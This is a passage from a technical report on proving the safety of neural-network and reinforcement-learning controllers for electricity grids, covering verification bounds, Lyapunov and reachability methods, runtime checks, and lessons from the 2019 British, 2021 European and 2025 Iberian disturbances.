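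Limit tightening avoids any correction during operation. The designer trains the network on limits stricter than the real ones, so that its mistakes stay within the real limits. In the two-line example, suppose training against 980 MW instead of 1,000 MW shifts the learned rule to

export = d − 1.1 × max(0, d − 1,000)

The largest possible export is now exactly 1,000 MW, so the certified violation is zero. But the tightening also reduces exports that were already safe. At a demand of 1,400 MW, the network exports 960 MW, down from 982 MW. Electricity costs £40 more per megawatt-hour to generate in the city, so this reduction adds £880 an hour, which projection would have avoided.

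The necessary tightening depends on the certified worst case, so it could be large. The network that Chevalier and colleagues tested needed limits 20% above the real ones. If its errors scaled with the limits, it would have to be trained on limits about 17% below the real ones. Cheap generators would then run below full output at peak demand, when there might be no schedule that met the tightened limits. Training on a wider range of loads or with certified bounds would be worth trying first, because neither method deliberately gives up capacity. A later section considers how much capacity a loose bound would leave unused on a real grid.

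### Grid size and the N-1 rule

In principle, the N-1 rule is not hard to add under the DC approximation. When line i fails, its flow moves to the other lines in fixed proportions, so the flow on line k becomes

fₖ + Dₖᵢfᵢ

where fₖ and fᵢ are the flows before the fault and Dₖᵢ depends only on the network. The new flow is linear in the old ones, so it fits the same kind of proof.

Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation*, used an equivalent formula to bound dispatch problems with up to 8,316 nodes and 6,289 contingencies. They calculated an upper limit on the surplus any schedule could achieve, counting overloads as a cost, but did not verify a neural network. This limit can quickly show that a case has no acceptable schedule, but not that a particular schedule is safe. For the largest grid, calculating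 it took about 24 seconds on average for each period of the schedule. On grids of up to 617 nodes, where Gurobi could find the exact answer, the average error was below 4% for each size of grid, and the largest single error was 23%. They had no exact answer to compare with on the larger grids.

The table compares the largest grids in these studies.

| Study | Largest grid | Power-flow model | N-1 rule | What the bound covers |
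|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 nodes | DC and AC | Only in the training examples | Whether a label can change |
| Venzke and colleagues | 300 nodes | DC | No | Generator output and line flows |
| Chevalier and colleagues, generator test | 300 nodes | DC | No | Generator output |
| Chevalier and colleagues, N-1 test | 4 nodes | DC | Yes | Line flows after a failure |
| Giraud and colleagues | 793 nodes | AC | No | Generator output, voltage and line flows |
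| Tekeler and colleagues | 8,316 nodes | DC | Yes, 6,289 contingencies | The best possible surplus, with no neural network |

A grid of 793 nodes is slightly larger than the model of England and Wales that Ríos and colleagues used in the 1990s. But among the studies that verified a neural network's generator settings, only the 4-node test covered the N-1 rule.

In that test, Chevalier and colleagues used a network with only four units and let each load vary over only a twentieth of the range used in training. Gurobi proved that the network's schedules were secure in all six versions of the problem. The new method, designed to suit graphics processors, proved this in only two, both with line limits more than 50% above normal. The method was only the first step of a full search, which could have split the problem further, so the other four results reflect a loose bound, not an unsafe network.

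Scaling this up would require many more checks. Using the extra layers to compare every margin at once would add almost two million units for a grid of 1,000 lines, compared with 1,000 units in the network that Chevalier and colleagues verified on the 300-node grid. A verifier could instead check the limits in smaller groups, and most would probably be easy to prove, just as most limits in ordinary N-1 dispatch never affect the answer.

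The problem is harder with full AC physics because there is no fixed formula for the voltages after a fault like the one for line flows. A neural network that predicts voltages would probably have to predict a separate set for every contingency, each with its own errors and bounds. Even then, the proof would cover only the states before and after the fault, not whether the grid gets safely from one to the other.

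## Proving that a controller stays safe over time

A controller that acts many times a second changes the conditions it will respond to next, so a series of acceptable actions can still lead to an unsafe state. Suppose the voltage at a solar farm is 3% too high and the controller corrects half of the error at each step. The error shrinks to 1.5%, then 0.75%. If the controller instead corrects by two and a half times the error, the voltage goes to 4.5% too low, then 6.75% too high, and the swings keep growing.

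The proofs in the previous section bound one answer at a time, so they can't rule this out. A guarantee about a whole trajectory can come from a quantity that the controller always reduces, from a calculation of every state the grid could enter, or from a trusted mechanism that overrides the controller when necessary.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function measures how far a system is from the state it should settle in. It is zero in that state and positive everywhere else. If it keeps falling whenever it is positive, the system must return to that state.

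The proof is short for a single spinning machine with a battery beside it. Let ω be the deviation of the frequency from normal, M the machine's inertia and D the damping, which exists because demand falls slightly when frequency does. Let u(ω) be the power that the battery absorbs, with a negative value when it supplies power. Then

M × dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω)

Take V = ½Mω² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is

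dV/dt = −Dω² − ω × u(ω)

If the battery absorbs power when frequency is high and supplies it when frequency is low, ω and u(ω) have the same sign. Neither term can then be positive, and V falls until the frequency is back to normal. The proof uses no other property of u, so u could be any neural network whose output has the same sign as ω.

In a whole grid, generators also exchange power with one another, and after a power station fails, the frequency settles at a new value rather than returning to normal. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, found a Lyapunov function for this case. They proved that the grid settles if each device's response is zero at normal frequency and always increases with the deviation. They then built neural networks that always meet these conditions. Each network's units switch on one after another as the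 deviation grows, each changing the slope of the response, and training can choose any slopes that are not negative.

Since the guarantee comes from the structure of the neural network, nobody has to run a verifier after training. The proof also holds for grids of any size and almost any layout, a large advantage over the methods in the previous section. It assumes that voltages are constant, lines have no losses, a balanced state exists, and the phase angles at neighbouring nodes differ by less than 90 degrees.

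Cui and colleagues tested the controllers in simulation on a 39-node model of the New England grid with ten generators, using a more detailed generator model than the one in the proof. The learned controllers scored about 11% better than optimised droop control, in which the response is proportional to the frequency deviation. The score combines the largest frequency deviation with a small penalty for control effort, so the 11% is not a financial saving. After a sudden increase in demand, the frequency fell about equally far with both kinds of controller, but the learned ones used much less power, which might reduce the cost of the batteries.

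Cui and colleagues also trained networks without the structural rule. Training on two-second trajectories appeared to succeed, but in the later simulation these networks made the grid oscillate wildly. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of trajectories that training can cover.

Operators need a stronger guarantee than stability. Suppose 1.8 GW of supply fails, batteries can provide at most 1 GW, and demand falls by 0.5 GW for each hertz that frequency drops. Demand must fall by the remaining 0.8 GW before the grid settles, so frequency drops by 1.6 Hz, to 48.4 Hz. The stability proof still holds, but 48.4 Hz is below the 48.8 Hz at which Britain starts cutting off customers.

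*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies the same rule to controllers that respond to the accumulated frequency deviation. This is a standard way to bring frequency back to normal instead of letting it settle at a different value.

A voltage controller's response must also not be too steep. In the opening example, the error shrinks only if the controller corrects by less than twice the error. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) limits how steeply each device's neural network can respond. The limit depends on how strongly the devices affect one another's voltages, and a single limit for all of them has to suit the worst case. Optimising the limits device by device reduced the average control cost by about 5% compared with a single limit, and by about 18% compared with the best linear controller. The improvement came from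 faster recovery with relatively little control effort, and doesn't mean that electricity bills would fall by 18%.

Rules that each device must obey by itself can be stricter than necessary. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) shows that devices that can communicate only need to satisfy a looser rule as a group, which widens the range of responses their controllers can learn. But the controllers then depend on a communication network.

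Another difficulty is that a fault changes the state the grid should settle into, and calculating the new state takes time. *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025) derives stability conditions that don't require this calculation and that engineers can check one component at a time. If this works on large grids, a manufacturer could certify a controller once, and the operator would not have to repeat the whole proof each time someone connected a battery.

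### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state the grid could be in at a given time, if it starts anywhere in a stated set and undergoes any disturbance within a stated bound. The sets for successive times together form a "reachable tube". If the tube never touches a limit, no trajectory can break that limit. This proof is closer to what an operator wants than a proof of stability, because it covers how far the frequency or power flow strays before the grid settles.

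For a small example, suppose that a controller removes a fifth of any frequency deviation at each step, while random changes in demand add up to 0.03 Hz in either direction:

next deviation = 0.8 × present deviation + disturbance

If the frequency starts within 0.05 Hz of normal, it is within 0.07 Hz after one step (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.03), 0.086 Hz after two and 0.099 Hz after three. The bound grows by less at each step and never passes 0.15 Hz, so the frequency always stays within a limit of 0.2 Hz.

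A weaker controller that removes only a tenth of the deviation at each step can let the deviation exceed 0.2 Hz at the ninth step. That takes nine disturbances in a row, all close to the maximum and in the same direction, so random simulations could easily miss it. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) makes the same point about the simulations engineers now use to study the seconds after a fault. Each produces one trajectory, and no number of them establishes the worst case.

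The calculation gets much harder as the grid grows. Even the simplest model has two variables for each generator, its angle and its speed. With ten generators there are 20 variables, and dividing each into ten ranges gives 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Practical methods carry a single simple shape, such as a box, through the equations. The work at each step grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, so each step takes about a thousand times as long for a grid ten times as large.

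A simple shape also has to include states that the grid can't reach, and this error can build up. Two generators that swing against each other behave like a pendulum. On a graph of angle against speed, with suitable scales, their state moves round a circle, and a square of possible states turns with it without growing. A program that stores only the highest and lowest value of each variable has to draw an upright square around the tilted one. If it does this every eighth of a swing, each new square is 1.41 times as wide as the last, and after one complete swing the square is 16 times as wide as the original.

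The Jordan transformation in the 2026 paper separates the equations' modes of oscillation so that each can have its own bound. This should prevent much of the false growth, and the paper reports fast calculations over long periods. The paper also uses a reduced model that keeps the main behaviour of generators, inverters (the power electronics that connect solar farms and batteries) and power flows. The tube therefore contains every trajectory of the reduced model, but the real grid could still leave it.

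An engineer can also divide the grid into areas. *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026) cites earlier work that does this to verify stability in larger networks. For each area, the program assumes a range for how neighbouring areas might behave, calculates the reachable set, and then checks that the neighbours stay within the assumed range. If the work grows with the cube of the number of variables, splitting 200 variables into ten areas of 20 makes each step about a hundred times faster. But the calculation for each area has to allow for the worst behaviour of all its neighbours at once, which makes the reachable sets larger.

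A neural network makes the problem even harder because, at every step, the program must bound the network's output over the whole current set, using methods like those in the previous section. A loose bound makes the next set larger, which makes the next bound looser. For a controller that acts every few milliseconds, a ten-second guarantee could require thousands of steps.

### Runtime checks

A runtime check uses a simple mechanism to test each of the neural network's actions before it takes effect, replacing any that fail with a trusted fallback. Only the mechanism and the fallback need a proof, so nothing has to be proved about the neural network itself.

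The test has to check that each action breaks no limit now and leaves the grid in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. Suppose a battery must always be able to deliver 300 MW for ten minutes after a fault, which takes 50 MWh. It holds 60 MWh, and a learned controller that trades on the electricity market proposes selling 150 MW for the next five minutes. The sale breaks no limit, but it would leave 47.5 MWh, which is too little to cover the fault, so the test should block it.

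*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to the voltage of a solar inverter in a microgrid, a small local network that can run by itself. The fallback was an ordinary droop controller, which they proved safe with a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state, and under the fallback, h never goes from positive to negative. The fallback can therefore still take over safely while h is positive.

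The check predicts h one step ahead. It hands control to the fallback if

(predicted h) − (largest possible prediction error) ≤ 0

or if any variable might leave the range for which the error bound is valid. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds.

The system ran on a simulator that engineers use to test real grid equipment. The table gives the average time the voltage took to settle.

| Equipment in the microgrid | Neural network | Droop fallback |
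|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms |
| Solar panels and diesel generator | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms |
| Solar panels, diesel generator and battery | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms |

The check never intervened in these runs, so it did not reduce performance. To see when it would act, Damare and colleagues substituted a bad controller that kept raising the voltage. The check took over at 492.1 volts on average, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. The normal value was 480 volts and the limit was 494.4, so even a good runtime check needs its own margin, in this case about the last sixth of the permitted rise.

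The largest of these systems had three devices. The barrier certificate was a polynomial with 41 terms for the first configuration, 67 for the second and 92 for the third. That growth is manageable, but a national grid has thousands of devices, and nobody has found a certificate for a system anywhere near that size.

### Learned dispatch and topology control

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and rewards it for good results. On transmission grids, researchers have mainly used it for redispatch and topology control (switching lines and rearranging the connections inside substations). Topology changes cost little, but there are many to choose from. A substation with two busbars (the conductors that equipment connects to) and seven pieces of equipment has 63 possible arrangements, and the number roughly doubles with each additional piece.

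Existing methods struggled on the test problems in *MARL2GRID-TR*, which Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) built with the French operator RTE. Several learned controllers share a grid of up to 118 substations and act every five simulated minutes for between a week and a month. The controller for one area of the largest grid has to choose among 65,706 actions. The simulator includes maintenance, and on the two larger grids it also disconnects lines without warning.

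The safe reinforcement learning method in this benchmark adds penalties for overloads and power cuts, and raises those penalties during training until the average violation falls below a target. This makes violations rarer, but they can still happen. *SAVER* (2021), a study of voltage control, aims for a provable safety guarantee both during training and in use, and calls the lack of one a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real grids.

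*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) adds a runtime check to topology control. Before each action, the check simulates the next step and blocks the action if any line would carry more than 98% of its rating. The table shows results on a small test grid after a forced line outage, averaged over 20 runs of up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions refused per run |
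|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 50 | 121% | – |
| The same, with the check | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller, with the check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

With the check, plain reinforcement learning survived three times as long, but lines still reached 114% of their rating on average. The check can block an action that would cause an overload, but its fallback is to do nothing, which doesn't relieve an overload that the outage has already caused. Unlike the fallback that Damare and colleagues proved safe, Malik's is safe only when the grid is already safe.

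The two-level controller, which chooses among a limited set of switching actions, almost never needed the check. But on a larger grid with 59 lines, the plain controller also survived every run without a check, and its peak loading was 88%, compared with 87% for a two-level controller with a check. Because the sample is small and the results are mixed, it is hard to say how much the check contributes.

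Malik doesn't give a cost in money, but how often a check refuses a learned controller's actions indicates how much of the controller's savings would be lost. Suppose the controller saves £10,000 an hour compared with the fallback. If the check refuses 15% of its actions, as it did with plain reinforcement learning, about £1,500 of that is lost. At the two-level controller's rate of 0.1%, the loss is about £10. An operator would therefore want a controller that rarely needs correcting, as well as a check that works.

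### SAGEflex

SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, concerns electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries. Britain expects to have millions of these devices within a decade, and one central computer could hardly calculate and send instructions to them all. Multi-agent reinforcement learning instead gives each device its own controller and trains the controllers to act well together. According to Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, system operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees.

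PSAL Oxford leads the project, and its page *ARIA SAGEflex* lists three objectives: to create test problems of increasing difficulty, to build software for training and comparing controllers, and to extend that software to work with ARIA's "gatekeeper", the safeguard meant to stand between an AI system and the equipment it controls. The team also intends to tell the gatekeeper's designers what a grid needs from it.

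The main published result is a training method. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard 123-node local grid, with 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators but no electric vehicles. Each device had its own neural network, with one hidden layer of 16 units. Every 15 minutes, the neural network set the device's power using eight local inputs, including price, outdoor temperature and the home's voltage, without communicating with other devices.

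The program trained all 1,000 neural networks using a full AC model of the local network. After simulating a batch of days, it calculated how a small change in each device's power would have changed the voltages, then adjusted the neural networks to reduce the cost and the violations. When the devices kept breaking a limit, it raised the penalty for doing so. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics processor, a third to a fifth of the time the best alternative needed.

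On one test day, training with the voltage limits reduced the worst excess over the limit from 3.6% of the normal voltage to just under 1%, so the voltage still went over the limit. It also raised the day's cost by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. Over 31 test days, the method cost about 12% less than a baseline in which batteries stayed idle, heat pumps held a fixed temperature and generators always ran at full power. A sensible conventional controller would probably beat that baseline too, so the 12% saving is weak evidence of what learning adds.

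Zhou and colleagues did not prove a bound on the remaining violations, and doing so would be difficult. The 1,000 networks have 16,000 hidden units in total, so a proof covering the 96 steps of a day would have to bound about 1.5 million unit values, compared with 1,000 for the network that Chevalier and colleagues verified. The units also have smooth activation functions, so the exact encoding for ReLUs, which switch on and off, does not apply.

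A runtime check may be more practical. Each home's inverter could cut its output whenever the local voltage passed the limit, whatever the neural network had chosen. But if hundreds of inverters cut their output at once, the voltage might drop too far, and they might then all raise their output together. Someone would still have to prove that the checks do not cause growing swings like those described at the start of this section.

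In the project's other listed output, Zhou and Morstyn used reinforcement learning to limit the power of a data centre's graphics processors so that the data centre can help stabilise grid frequency. The university is looking for companies to license the idea. Oxford University Innovation's *GridFlexDC* describes adjusting power within a second, and reports that frequency response in Britain activated less than 1% of its capacity in 2024. The data centre would therefore seldom have to slow down much.

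### Use on real grids

No transmission operator appears to run a formally verified learned controller, though an unreported example is possible because operators do not publish all their control software. The verified controllers described above have worked only in simulation. RTE's NAZA already acts on a real network, but it is not a learned controller.

Suppliers already sell other kinds of AI to grid companies, mostly for forecasting and for advising engineers. Many vendors at a 2025 Idaho National Laboratory workshop acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks (Huffman, 2025, *TAIGR*). After the workshop, the laboratory and industry partners launched a project on the safety and resilience of AI in grids. The laboratory also planned a voluntary testing programme, but as of August 2025 its working groups had not yet developed the test procedures. The laboratory has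 a full-scale test grid that can run at up to 138 kV.

The closest comparable field trial of AI control was much smaller and took place in Lubbock, Texas. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes software that coordinates inverters and batteries to control voltage. The team first connected the software to real inverters in a laboratory, where they could see how late messages affected it. They then used it at a wind-power test site and on a university microgrid that includes a data centre.

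Voltage at the site usually runs about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the intended value. The evidence is a comparison of one full day with the controller and one without. Weather and demand may have differed between the two days, and one good day is almost no evidence about rare failures. Sandia National Laboratories bases its confidence on these tests, not on a mathematical proof.

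In Britain, the transmission company National Grid took part in a trial that controlled electricity demand instead of the network. Emerald AI's software cut the power use of a cluster of 96 graphics processors by more than a third in under a minute without disrupting important work, according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*. A grid operator could buy this kind of response on the terms NESO already sets for batteries, without needing to know whether the software used a neural network. The operator would still have to consider whether many data centres running the same software might fail together.

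## Where the mathematical model departs from the real grid

A proof about a controller relies on a model of the grid, so the proof can be correct even when the real grid behaves differently. Bell lists the judgements engineers have to make before they simulate a fault: which equations are enough, what settings the equipment has, what state the grid starts in, and whether protection and automatic controls will work. Anyone verifying a controller would have to make the same judgements. At least one of these judgements was wrong in each of three large European disturbances since 2019.

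These three cases can't show how often such judgements fail, because a disturbance usually gets an official inquiry only when it goes beyond what the security rules cover. Britain's transmission network has hundreds of unplanned outages a year, and very few lead to power cuts because the rules cover most of them. The inquiries do show how the assumptions failed. Bell notes that every time customers in Britain have been cut off automatically in the last 20 years, the failures behind it were linked.

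### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe in which rising voltage disconnected one power plant after another. Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing any net work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Long lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage tends to rise when flows fall.

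ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The sequence below comes from ENTSO-E's briefing on the panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the full 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal, about 0.6 times a second |
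| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation spreads across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
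| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The operators dealt with the oscillations by reducing exports, switching more lines into service and fixing the flow on a direct-current link to France. This worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so the control room had disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. Engineers had to reconnect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in service.

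Most Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, because the rules required it. If they absorbed 20 units for every 100 MW, the 500 MW reduction in the last minute would have removed 100 units of absorption just as the grid needed more. Conventional power stations had to respond to voltage, but several large ones gave the required response less than 75% of the time. According to Balkan Green Energy News, a Spanish government committee found that some generating units produced reactive power when the operator needed them to absorb it.

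Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up for the rest. The Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 units. The voltage on its transmission side was just under 418 kV before it disconnected, well within limits, and 424 kV afterwards, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was too high on the plant's own side, because the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier. A model that covers only the transmission network does not include the voltage on the plant's side.

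Spain also allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted voltage and one at which a power station could disconnect. Some plants disconnected before the voltage reached their limit, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, counts at least ten disconnections in the panel's report that broke the rules. Automatic load shedding then raised the voltage further, because cutting off users took still more load off the lines.

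Whether the grid met the N-1 rule beforehand depends on what the test assumes. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations showed the grid was secure all morning. Red Eléctrica counts twelve failures (N-12) and concludes that the event went far beyond the rule. But many of the twelve were plants that disconnected because the voltage was already too high, so they were hardly independent failures. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after losing 355 MW at Granada, and operators routinely prepare for much larger single losses. It had therefore probably stopped being N-1 secure by 12:32, although no calculation showed this. Red Eléctrica (2025) confirmed that its daily calculations always assumed every plant would follow the rules.

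The generating companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, which a study for their trade association found had too little capacity available to absorb reactive power and had managed the grid badly (Strategic Energy, 2025). A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Red Eléctrica replaced the unit overnight but decided, after a security assessment in the morning, that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. A verified scheduling program that used the same grid model could have made the same decision with a correct proof.

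The voltage controller from the previous section, which halves the error at each step, shows how this can happen. Suppose it acts through power stations that respond in the wrong direction, with two-fifths of the expected strength. Each step then adds a fifth to the error, which grows from 3% to 3.6% and then 4.3%. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only if the power stations respond as the model assumes.

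Better controllers at the plants might have prevented the blackout. The panel found in simulations that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have stopped the cascade. But those controllers would not have needed a proof. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the renewable plants could already have controlled voltage if the rules had required it. Verification might have been more useful against the first oscillation, which Red Eléctrica traces to a probable control fault at one solar plant near Badajoz. A stability proof for that plant's controls might have exposed the fault, and without the oscillation the operators would not have reduced exports when they did.

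### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

The British power cut began when lightning caused a fault, which the transmission network cleared within 80 milliseconds. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) lists the losses that followed.

| Source of the loss | Size | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators that reacted to the jolt in voltage | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Hornsea 1, an offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
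| Steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Small generators that reacted to the rapid fall in frequency | 350–430 MW | about 1,500 MW |
| Change in supply or demand that the operator could not explain | 100 MW | about 1,600 MW |
| First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | about 1,800 MW |
| Small generators that disconnected at 49 Hz | 200 MW | about 2,000 MW |

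The operator held enough reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW. The first three losses, all within about a second, already exceeded that amount. About a minute later, frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, and the local networks automatically cut off 892 MW of demand, affecting 1.15 million customers. But demand on the transmission grid fell by only 350 MW, which indicates that roughly 550 MW of small generation disconnected at the same time.

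The Hornsea wind farm contributed most to the initial loss. Its voltage control became unstable after the lightning, and output fell from 799 MW to 62 MW. Current News reports that the operator had already planned a software update for 13 August to fix the problem, and installed it on 10 August, the day after the power cut.

If Hornsea had stayed connected, the initial loss would have been 394 MW. Frequency would have fallen about a third as fast, probably too slowly to disconnect the next group of small generators. Even if both gas turbines at Little Barford had stopped, the total loss would have been about 790 MW, within the reserve. A verified voltage controller at Hornsea could therefore have prevented the power cut, provided the proof covered the network conditions during and after a lightning fault.

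Verifying the national operator's controller would have made no difference, because its specification would have included the operator's own assumption that the largest loss would be 1,000 MW. A proof about Little Barford's control logic might not have helped either. The steam turbine shut down because its speed sensors disagreed, and shutting down in that case may be what a designer would specify.

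### Continental Europe, 8 January 2021

The third event began inside a substation at Ernestinovo in Croatia, when a busbar coupler opened. A busbar coupler is a switch that joins two busbars, letting power pass between the lines connected to each. Large flows were crossing the Balkans towards the north-west that afternoon, and the current through the coupler had exceeded its protection setting. The power moved to other lines, which overloaded and disconnected in turn. About 43 seconds after the coupler opened, continental Europe had split into two separate grids.

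The north-western grid was suddenly about 6.3 GW short, more than twice the 3 GW loss that continental operators plan for. Its frequency fell to about 49.74 Hz. The operators disconnected about 1.7 GW of demand from large industrial users in France and Italy, as their contracts allowed. Few other users lost supply, and the operators rejoined the two grids after about an hour.

The earlier security analysis had not properly covered the loss of the coupler, although ordinary power-flow equations can represent it. A verified scheduling program given the same list of contingencies would have certified the same flows. If the operators had used its proof to justify higher flows, the split could have been worse. Adding couplers to the list takes little computing time, and the larger drawback is that the calculation may show that flows have to be lower.

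### Proofs that cover more behaviour

One remedy is to prove safety for a range of plant behaviour instead of a single assumed response. Engineers call this range an uncertainty set. If the voltage controller corrects a fraction g of the error, the next error is

(1 − g) × present error

If g stays between 0.2 and 1.8, the error shrinks by at least a fifth at each step, even if g varies from step to step. A proof for that range would still hold if power stations responded much more weakly than expected. It would not cover the reversed response, where g is −0.2, and no proof for a wider range could, because the voltage then moves further and further from its target.

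Wider sets cost capacity. In the two-line example, arming 300 MW of wind farms to disconnect after a fault lets the lines carry 1,300 MW instead of 1,000 MW. If some of the wind farms might not respond, a proof has to assume that they won't:

| Share of the 300 MW that might not respond | Flow allowed | Hourly saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,300 MW | £12,000 |
| 10% | 1,270 MW | £10,800 |
| 50% | 1,150 MW | £6,000 |
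| All | 1,000 MW | £0 |

With the widest set, the lines carry no more than they did under preventive action. The operator could arm more wind farms instead. With 334 MW armed, the lines could carry 1,300 MW even if a tenth of the armed capacity failed to respond, but the operator would need more reserve in case all of it responded.

Covering a wider set of disturbances is sometimes cheap. Judging by NESO's recent figures, battery response costs about £16,000 a year per megawatt, so covering a loss of 1,500 MW instead of 1,000 MW would cost about £8 million more a year. The price in 2019 was probably higher, since Britain had fewer batteries. For voltage, the Iberian panel recommends that Spain keep strictly to the European range of 380 to 420 kV. The gap between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which generators may disconnect would then grow from 0–5 kV to 15–20 kV. To stay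 in the narrower range, Spain needs more equipment that can absorb reactive power, and the gas plants it has run for this purpose since the blackout have been expensive.

### Models fitted to measured behaviour

Operators can also model plants using their measured behaviour instead of the behaviour the rules require. Red Eléctrica found that renewable plants missed their reactive power requirement in about 22% of cases, mostly at low output. Plants often reduce output on sunny mornings with low prices, and a model that included these failures would have shown less control over voltage on such a morning. The operator could then have started another power station.

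The data can be hard to get. Red Eléctrica had no high-speed measurements from the two substations near Badajoz where 727 MW disconnected. It also could not observe plants below 1 MW, including rooftop solar panels, and it attributes nearly 700 MW of lost output around 12:22 to these plants. Even after the blackout, the expert panel had great difficulty getting good data from several local network operators and generating companies.

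More accurate models also take longer to run. Bell distinguishes ordinary dynamic simulation, which tracks the size and angle of each voltage, from a much more demanding kind that follows the electrical waves themselves. Engineers may need the second kind to represent inverters correctly. The proofs in the previous two sections mostly used simpler models than either kind of simulation, and verifying a controller against more detailed models would be harder.

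Measurements from normal operation can also miss the behaviour that matters most. A plant that will disconnect at 430 kV looks the same at 410 kV as one that will stay connected. To tell them apart, operators have to inspect the protection settings or wait for a plant to disconnect. The panel recommends both checking the settings and investigating unexpected disconnections during ordinary operation. Between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, as voltage recovered, railway transformers at two substations near Zaragoza had disconnected although the transmission voltage was within limits. Red Eléctrica now regards this as a prelude to the disconnections at power plants an hour and a half later.

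### Detecting that an assumption has failed

The runtime checks in the previous section test whether a proposed action is safe according to a model. A monitor of assumptions tests the model itself. It predicts a measurement and raises an alarm if

|measured value − predicted value| > tolerance

for longer than a set time. For example, if a group of plants should absorb 500 units of reactive power but absorbs only 350, a monitor with a tolerance of 100 would raise an alarm. The operator would then switch to a fallback that does not rely on those plants.

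A monitor's usefulness depends on what triggers its alarm. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, shows that none of the oscillations before the blackout met Europe's official criteria for an incident. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds, and the criteria require more than 30. A monitor with these thresholds would have raised no alarm about the oscillations or the voltage. A monitor that compared each plant's reactive power with its required response could have raised an alarm much earlier.

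Early warning would have been valuable in Spain because the fallback was slow. After 12:22, the control room decided to start another gas plant in the south, but the fastest suitable one needed an hour and a half. Red Eléctrica later traced the first signs of the fast oscillation back to 10:30. With an alarm at that time, the control room could have had the plant online by noon. But an alarm sensitive enough to catch such small signs would probably also sound on many harmless mornings.

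False alarms reduce the saving. If the two-line scheme saves £12,000 an hour and the monitor switches it off in one hour out of ten, the average saving falls to £10,800 an hour. The operator must also buy the reserve that the fallback needs in advance, since it can't be sure any will be available when an alarm occurs.

Monitoring helps less when a fault causes the assumption to fail. Britain lost more than 1,130 MW of generation within about a second in 2019, and Europe's grid split within 43 seconds in 2021. Engineers could not have redispatched power stations in one second, and only an automatic scheme prepared beforehand could have responded within 43 seconds. Guarding against hidden weaknesses like these requires keeping capacity free before the fault.

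The fallback also needs to be checked for effects beyond the problem it was designed to solve. The French and Spanish operators had an agreed procedure for damping oscillations. It worked each time they used it on 28 April, but it also contributed to the rise in voltage. Someone could have proved that the procedure damps oscillations without discovering this effect if the specification did not include voltage.

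### One error in many devices

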